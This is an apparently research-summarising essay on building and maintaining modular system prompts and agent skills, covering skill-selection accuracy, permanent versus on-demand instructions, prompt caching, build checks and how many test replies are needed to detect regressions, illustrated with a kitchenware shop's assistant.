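Similar descriptions seem to cause more errors in choosing a module than a large number of modules does. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple search that ranks skills by their similarity to the task. When the other skills were chosen at random, its first choice was right 98 percent of the time with five skills and 84 percent with 100. When the others resembled the right one, these figures fell to 71 and 53 percent, so the search did worse with five similar skills than with 100 random ones.

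*SkillCoach* (2026) found a similar weakness in a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose score for selecting skills fell from 92 to 44. The study links this drop to plausible alternatives in the library.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, ran what the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) calls the clearest controlled test of library size. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to pick the one skill that fitted a request from a library of 5 to 200 invented skills. They chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20 percent of the time with 200. Li fitted a curve to the results:

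accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N / κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, and γ controls how steeply accuracy falls. κ, the number of skills at which accuracy drops to half of α, was 84 for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o mini. On this curve, accuracy falls below 0.75 at roughly 40 skills. The curve is smooth, and accuracy fell steadily from about 30 skills, although Li describes the decline as a phase transition.

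In a second test, Li kept the number of skills at 20. The models always chose correctly when all 20 were distinct, but accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower when the library was ten pairs of similar skills, such as one for adding numbers and one for averaging them. These models are old, and newer ones can probably handle larger libraries. But the results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that similar skills remain a problem.

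The kitchenware shop has only a handful of modules, far fewer than the number at which Li's models failed. It could still cause errors by keeping separate modules for returns and for damaged goods, because a message about a cracked pan fits both. The shop could merge the two modules, or state in each description what the module doesn't cover. For larger libraries, Li suggests that the model first choose a category and then a skill within it, and reports that early results support this.

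### The same instructions, permanent or on demand

Most skills benchmarks compare agents that have skills with agents that have none. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of SkillsBench, hand-picked skills raised the average score by 16.6 points but lowered scores on 13 of 87 tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey that uses an earlier version of the benchmark, reports a gain of 18.6 points for two or three skills and 5.9 points for four or more. The gain may be smaller with four or more because those tasks are harder. Neither result shows whether the same text would have worked as well in a permanent prompt.

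Experiments with AGENTS.md files show what permanent text can cost. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without such a file. They used 300 tasks from well-known software projects, for which the agents' own models wrote the files. They also used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, where they could compare machine-written files with ones that the projects' developers had already written. The changes below are relative to having no file:

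| File | Tasks completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, well-known projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Machine-written, lesser-known projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Human-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that machine-written files make agents less successful, although Mason's use of it might suggest that it does. The human-written files did significantly better than the machine-written ones. The average cost increase also covers a wide range across models, from about 6 percent for GPT-5.1 mini to 42 percent for GPT-5.2.

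The agents generally followed the instructions in these files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Part of the gap may be because projects that don't mention uv don't use it. With either kind of file, the agents also ran more tests and searched and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Loading the same instructions on demand would save the company this cost only when a module is irrelevant to the task and the agent doesn't load it.

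*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) directly compared permanent and on-demand instructions. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted those 15 and two more. Each agent tried every task three times with no file, three times with the full AGENTS.md in its context, and three times with files it could open when needed.

| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
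|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 59% |
| Permanent | 56% | 57% |
| On demand | 56% | 53% |

The differences could be due to chance, but with so few tasks the experiment had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. The conditions also differed in more than the loading method. In two of the projects, the on-demand text was a generated guide, about 10 times as long as the permanent file in one project and about 18 times as long in the other.

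For the third project, a compiler called opshin, the permanent and on-demand files had the same text, including a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the permanent file and 1.7 times with the on-demand one. The warning therefore seems to have worked at least as well on demand, but these figures come from four or five tasks and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing what to open was also easy, because there was only one file.

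Khatri examined attempts that narrowly failed and found that they usually failed because of a programming mistake rather than missing information about the project. If that is typical, even perfect instructions would rarely change the outcome, so task success is a poor way to compare methods of loading instructions. The shop needs to know whether its assistant follows the returns policy, which neither experiment tested.

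### One prompt or several specialised calls

A developer can also load different instructions into separate model calls. Li compared this with using a single call on three kinds of task, with GPT-4o mini throughout. For school mathematics, for example, one call broke the problem into steps, a second solved it and a third checked the answer. The single-call version used one prompt that asked the model to do all three in order.

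| Task | Several calls | One call | Tokens saved by one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (3 calls) | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Programming (3 calls) | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Questions that combine several facts (4 calls) | 84% | 88% | 58% |

The single call was about as accurate as the separate calls and took half as long on average. The programming result means little, because Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax. More importantly, the steps in each task worked towards the same answer, so there was no reason for their instructions to conflict. Li's comparison also excludes arrangements in which the calls need private information or have opposing aims. It suggests that splitting ordinary reasoning into several calls may waste money, but it doesn't test whether separate calls help when one set of instructions interferes with another.

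Specialised calls also have a selection problem. The shop could have a small model sort incoming messages into sales, returns and delivery, and pass each to a model that has only the rules for that subject. If the first model sorts a message wrongly, the second has the wrong rules and no list of other modules to load. If a customer asks for a discount, a refund and early delivery in one message, no single category covers it. The shop could send the message to all three models, but would then need another call to combine their answers.

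### Taking a refusal rule out of the prompt

A separate filter can enforce a refusal rule without relying on the answering model to load or follow it. The shop's filter could check every reply for discounts that aren't on a list of current offers. Anthropic likewise advises developers to use hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically, when a skill's instructions aren't reliable enough. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool, ContextCov, that turns rules from AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 percent with the checks and 67.0 percent with the rules only in the prompt.

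Replacing the rule in the prompt with a filter, instead of using both, can let more violations through and block more replies. Suppose the assistant has the discount rule but still breaks it in 10 percent of the conversations where a customer asks for money off. If the filter catches 90 percent of the violations, 1 percent of these customers get an unauthorised offer. If the shop removes the rule and the assistant then offers discounts in half of these conversations, 5 percent of the customers get one. The filter also blocks replies in 45 percent of the conversations, so many customers get a standard message instead of a helpful refusal.

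The filter and the assistant can also have conflicting information about what the shop allows. If the list of offers is out of date, the filter may block a correct reply about the spring sale. The assistant isn't told why its reply was blocked, so it may make the same offer again when the customer repeats the question. The shop can prevent this by telling the assistant what the filter checks, but that puts the discount rule back into the assistant's context.

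## What does separate maintenance make easier to change and test?

Separate files let the kitchenware shop's departments edit their own rules, and a program can check how the files fit together. The program doesn't interpret the rules, so to find out how an edit affects the assistant, the shop has to send the assistant customer requests and score its replies.

### What a build program can catch

In the Google post on joining prompt files, Mahesh recommends treating a prompt like software that a program builds from source files. The program runs four checks before the rendered prompt reaches a model:

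| Check | Fault it catches | Related fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing import | A file to be inserted doesn't exist | The file exists but is out of date |
| Undefined variable | A blank has no value | A blank has the wrong value |
| Circular import | Two files insert each other endlessly | Two files contradict each other |
| Comparison with the approved copy | The source files no longer produce the stored prompt | Somebody approved a bad prompt |

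In the last check, the program renders the prompt again and stops the release if the result differs from the stored copy. In the example in Mahesh's post, the rendered prompt lacks the text of both shared modules, presumably to save space. In a real project, that omission would leave the agent without its safety rules, and comparing the prompt with a complete approved copy would reveal the missing text.

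A prompt can still pass every check and contradict itself. Suppose the shop uses the same files for web chat and text messages, with a different length limit for each:

In this example, the main file inserts the refusals module and then the tone module. The refusals module reads, "Refuse in one sentence and give the reason in a second." The tone module reads, "Sentences per answer: at most [limit]," where [limit] is a placeholder for a number.

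Web chat:       limit = 3
Text messages:  limit = 1
```

The structural checks pass because both files exist, neither inserts the other, and the limit always has a value. The web version works, but the text-message version has a hard conflict because a refusal needs two sentences and the limit allows fewer. An editor who reads only the two modules can't see the conflict, since the limit is set in the settings. Once somebody approves the rendered text, the comparison with the approved copy will pass too.

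Mahesh argues from engineering experience. The post includes no measurements of how models behave with such prompts, how much time the method saves, or how many mistakes it prevents.

### Ownership, reuse and rollback

The case for separate files is still plausible. Review software can usually require a particular person to approve changes to a particular file, so the shop can make sure a lawyer approves any change to the refusal rules. Reviewers also have less text to read, although a short edit can still cause spillover.

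A shared module prevents what Mahesh calls copy-paste drift, in which teams copy a rule and then edit the copies differently. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) found duplicate prompts within 12 of 92 public projects, where 830 prompts accounted for 1,846 duplicated instances. These figures don't measure how often the copies diverge. Sharing a module also means that a mistake in it reaches every assistant that uses it. For example, a new rule on explaining refusals might suit the shop's email assistant but break the one that sends text messages.

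Rollback means restoring an earlier version. With separate files, the shop can restore last week's tone rules and keep this week's refund policy. It could do the same with a monolithic prompt, since version-control software also keeps a single file's history, but somebody would have to pick out the right lines. In both cases, the shop may not have tested the old tone rules with the new refund policy.

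### How often edits introduce inconsistencies

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) has the best count of faulty edits. It covers 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source Python projects. A language model flagged 205 of the changes as possibly inconsistent with the rest of the prompt. Two of the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 15, or 1.2 percent of all changes.

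Eight of the 15 were contradictory rules. One prompt contained a request for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and, later, the instruction "Keep it short!" In another inconsistent prompt, a developer reduced the amount of code to write at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end. A template with one variable for the number would have prevented that mistake. None of Mahesh's checks would have caught the contradiction about chapters.

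At a constant rate of 1.2 percent per edit, 100 independent edits would have a 70 percent chance of introducing at least one inconsistency. The true rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the changes that the model didn't flag. The prompts were also mostly for single tasks, and a long system prompt has more rules that a new rule could contradict.

Prompts also tend to grow. In the same study, 30 percent of the edits were additions and 9 percent were removals. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises similar research on coding agents' instruction files, which keep growing because developers rarely delete old instructions.

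Developers often leave little record of why they changed a prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that only 204 of 931 commit messages, the notes that developers attach to saved changes, mentioned the prompt. Of these, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts". With notes like these, a company can restore an old prompt but may not know which problem it is bringing back.

Only seven of the 101 projects with a documented prompt change had test cases or sample inputs that let the researchers compare the old and new versions. The model's replies changed as intended in four of those projects, didn't change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one.

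Review can be superficial too. Dos Santos and colleagues examined 383 pull requests (proposed changes that others can discuss before accepting) involving the 100 instruction files in their sample. Only 17 contained a relevant discussion between people about the file. Twenty-four of the files had never changed since their creation, although development continued in all of those projects.

These studies don't compare split prompts with undivided ones, so they can't show whether modules lead to fewer mistakes. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026), the plan for a study of how such files change, excludes skills and imported fragments.

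### What an edit to one module does

The edit histories of skills provide more direct evidence. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of public skills and selected 300 rules that maintainers had added, most of which named a command, a file or something similar. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that required the rule without mentioning it. Sixteen open-weight models then answered each request with only the skill's name and description, with the old version, and with the new version.

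Compliance averaged about 25 percent with the old version and 66 percent with the new one. Most of the gain came from commands and file names that the old version didn't contain, which a model was unlikely to guess. When the old version already contained the name, compliance rose by only 8 percentage points.

Side effects were small. Edits that changed only prose or examples raised compliance with the skill's existing rules by 1.7 points on four small models. On requests that didn't call for the new rule, six models used its command or name 2 to 6 points more often than before. But rules about commands and files are relatively narrow. An edit to tone or refusals applies to more replies and could have larger side effects.

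When maintainers deleted a duplicate of a rule, compliance with that rule fell by 12 points, though this exploratory result comes from only 27 cases. Repeating a rule may therefore help a model follow it, even if the repetition makes the text harder to maintain.

Although skills are kept in separate files, they also often changed together with other instructions. Among commits of similar size in the same projects, 23 percent of those that revised a skill also changed the agent's configuration, such as CLAUDE.md, compared with 18.5 percent of those that didn't.

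### More versions than anyone can read

Mahesh's example has one condition, whether the agent may recommend repairs, so it can produce two prompts. With k independent on/off conditions, there are 2ᵏ possible prompts. Two modules can also conflict with each other, and n modules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Number of conditions or modules | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered prompts from this many conditions | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
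| Pairs among this many modules | 10 | 45 | 190 |

Splitting a text doesn't create these pairs, but if every department reviews only its own module, there may be nobody who reads the whole prompt. The shop could avoid this by showing reviewers each change in both the module and the rendered prompt.

Ten on/off conditions produce about a thousand versions of a prompt, too many for anyone to read, but six well-chosen versions are enough to include every pair of conditions in all four combinations of on and off. This method, which software testers call pairwise testing, can still miss a conflict that appears only when three conditions have particular settings. A comparison of labels like Mason's can narrow down which pairs of modules people need to read together.

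### Why caching favours a stable beginning

The cost of processing long prompts also limits how a company can order its modules. With prompt caching, the provider stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of reused tokens at roughly a tenth of the normal price.

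The reuse stops at the first difference, because the model's computations for each token depend on the tokens before it.

Suppose the shop's prompt has 10,000 tokens, 100 of which describe the current customer. If those 100 come last, the other 9,900 can be reused at a tenth of the normal price, so a request costs about as much as 1,090 ordinary tokens (9,900/10 + 100), ignoring any charge for storing the text. If they come first, the shop pays full price for all 10,000.

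In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how caching affected costs for research agents with 10,000-token system prompts. In the baseline, a changing identifier at the start of the prompt prevented any reuse of cached text. The best caching method for each of four models cut total costs by 41 to 80 percent. They advise putting changing content at the end of the system prompt and warn that changes to the list of tools can also prevent reuse.

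A program that joins modules can easily get this wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular agent projects. In 41 of them, the beginning of the prompt wasn't stable. In 15 of these, the program had rebuilt it in a different order, and in another 13 it had included a changing value, such as the time. One project, Hermes-Agent, reassembled its system prompt at every turn, which raised costs by about 75 percent.

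Of the 120 faults, 108 caused no error. The agents kept giving correct answers, so ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. A build program could catch many such faults by rendering the prompt for two customers and checking how much of the beginning is identical.

The cheapest order therefore puts modules that never change first, then those that vary by product or channel, then personal details. The model may follow the rules better in a different order, since order can decide which of two conflicting rules it follows. If the shop moves its refusal rules to save money, it should test them again. On-demand modules avoid part of this problem because they arrive after the system prompt and leave its beginning unchanged.

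### Testing a module, a pair and the whole prompt

The method Wang and colleagues used for skills can also test a single module. The shop can send the same requests with no discount rule, with the old rule and with the new one. The responses without the rule show how much of the behaviour comes from training. Some requests should fall just outside the rule, such as a question about an advertised sale, to check whether the assistant applies it too widely.

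To test two modules together, the shop needs requests to which both apply. A text message asking for a discount involves both the refusal and tone rules, but a delivery question doesn't. The shop can compare the failure rate for the pair with the rate for each module alone, as in the earlier experiments on conflict scores.

The final tests have to use the rendered prompt, because a module that works alone can fail there, as Jo's reasoning method did.

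Egami and Hamasaki propose scoring each reply separately against each module's requirements. This shows which module the assistant failed to follow, but not which one caused the failure. They used a language model as the judge and didn't check its verdicts against people's, which a company should do on a sample. Passing these checks also doesn't guarantee a better outcome for the user. In Wang and colleagues' agent tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 81 percent of tasks with the new skill, up from 62 percent. But on the 36 tasks with an automatic check of the final result, its success rate rose only from 67 to 69 percent.

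### How many replies a test needs

A handful of replies can reveal a broken prompt, but not a modest decline. Suppose the assistant follows the discount rule 95 percent of the time, and the shop wants to notice if an edit reduces this to 90 percent. By common convention, it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. The number of replies it needs from each version is approximately:

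n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. The middle bracket reflects how much each version's result varies by chance. Detecting a fall from 95 to 80 percent would take about 70 replies per version, but detecting a fall from 99 to 98 percent would take about 2,300.

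In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried their proposed testing method with 25 prompts, running each three to five times, for at most 125 replies per model. A test of that size would detect a fall from 95 to 90 percent only about a third of the time. They call the trial exploratory and leave open how many runs a reliable test needs.

The formula also assumes replies are independent. Five replies to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so 430 different requests give more information than 86 requests sent five times each.

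Chishti and colleagues' method blocks an update when the results for a type of risk miss a set threshold, which in one example is zero security violations. Even if the shop finds no violations in 430 replies, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Testing many modules also produces more false alarms. If the shop tests 20 modules separately, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless edit will trigger at least one alarm about 64 percent of the time. The shop could keep the overall chance near 5 percent by lowering the chance for each module to 0.25 percent, but each module would then need about 820 replies per version. Testing all 190 pairs of modules would take about 163,000 replies, even with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each pair. The shop would do better to test only pairs that can apply to the same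 request, starting with those where a mistake would be expensive.

### Repeating the tests when the model changes

A prompt that passed its tests may fail them with a new model. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives an example involving short tests that programmers write inside the documentation of Python code. When writing code, Claude Haiku 3 kept all of these tests, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them.

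An average can hide such changes. If the old and new models each follow the discount rule in 950 of 1,000 test conversations, the overall rate is the same, but the new model's 50 failures may be in entirely different conversations. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. To find these cases, the shop has to keep each model's reply to every request as well as the overall rate.

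*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates or the search method changes, and after major updates to the documents the model uses. The tests check for broken constraints, such as weaker refusals, rather than different wording. Wang and colleagues found that older and newer models gained about equally from an added rule on average, which is somewhat reassuring about model changes, although an individual rule could still stop working.

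Providers can also alter a hosted model without changing its name, so a company may need to repeat the tests on a schedule. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspect the provider silently changed the model, but with so few runs the difference could have been chance.

### What a record of the prompt tells outsiders

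Regulators have begun to ask for system prompts, assuming that the text shows how a model will behave. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on what such instructions can achieve and finds contradictory claims about whether they produce stable behaviour. Some papers report that explicit priorities and layers of instructions help keep behaviour consistent. Others find that models stop following instructions over long conversations, break explicit rules, or behave differently when the order of instructions changes. The review sorts these claims without combining the results, so it doesn't estimate how stable a typical prompt is.

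Neumann and colleagues warn that rules based on the text alone can give policymakers a "false sense of control". Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, evaluators of the most advanced models receive the system prompt. But the code doesn't require version numbers, a change log, or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. Evaluators could therefore be studying a prompt that the company has already replaced.

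Version control can provide the missing history. To reconstruct what a model received in a particular conversation, a company also has to record the rendered prompt, any modules loaded later, and the version of the model.
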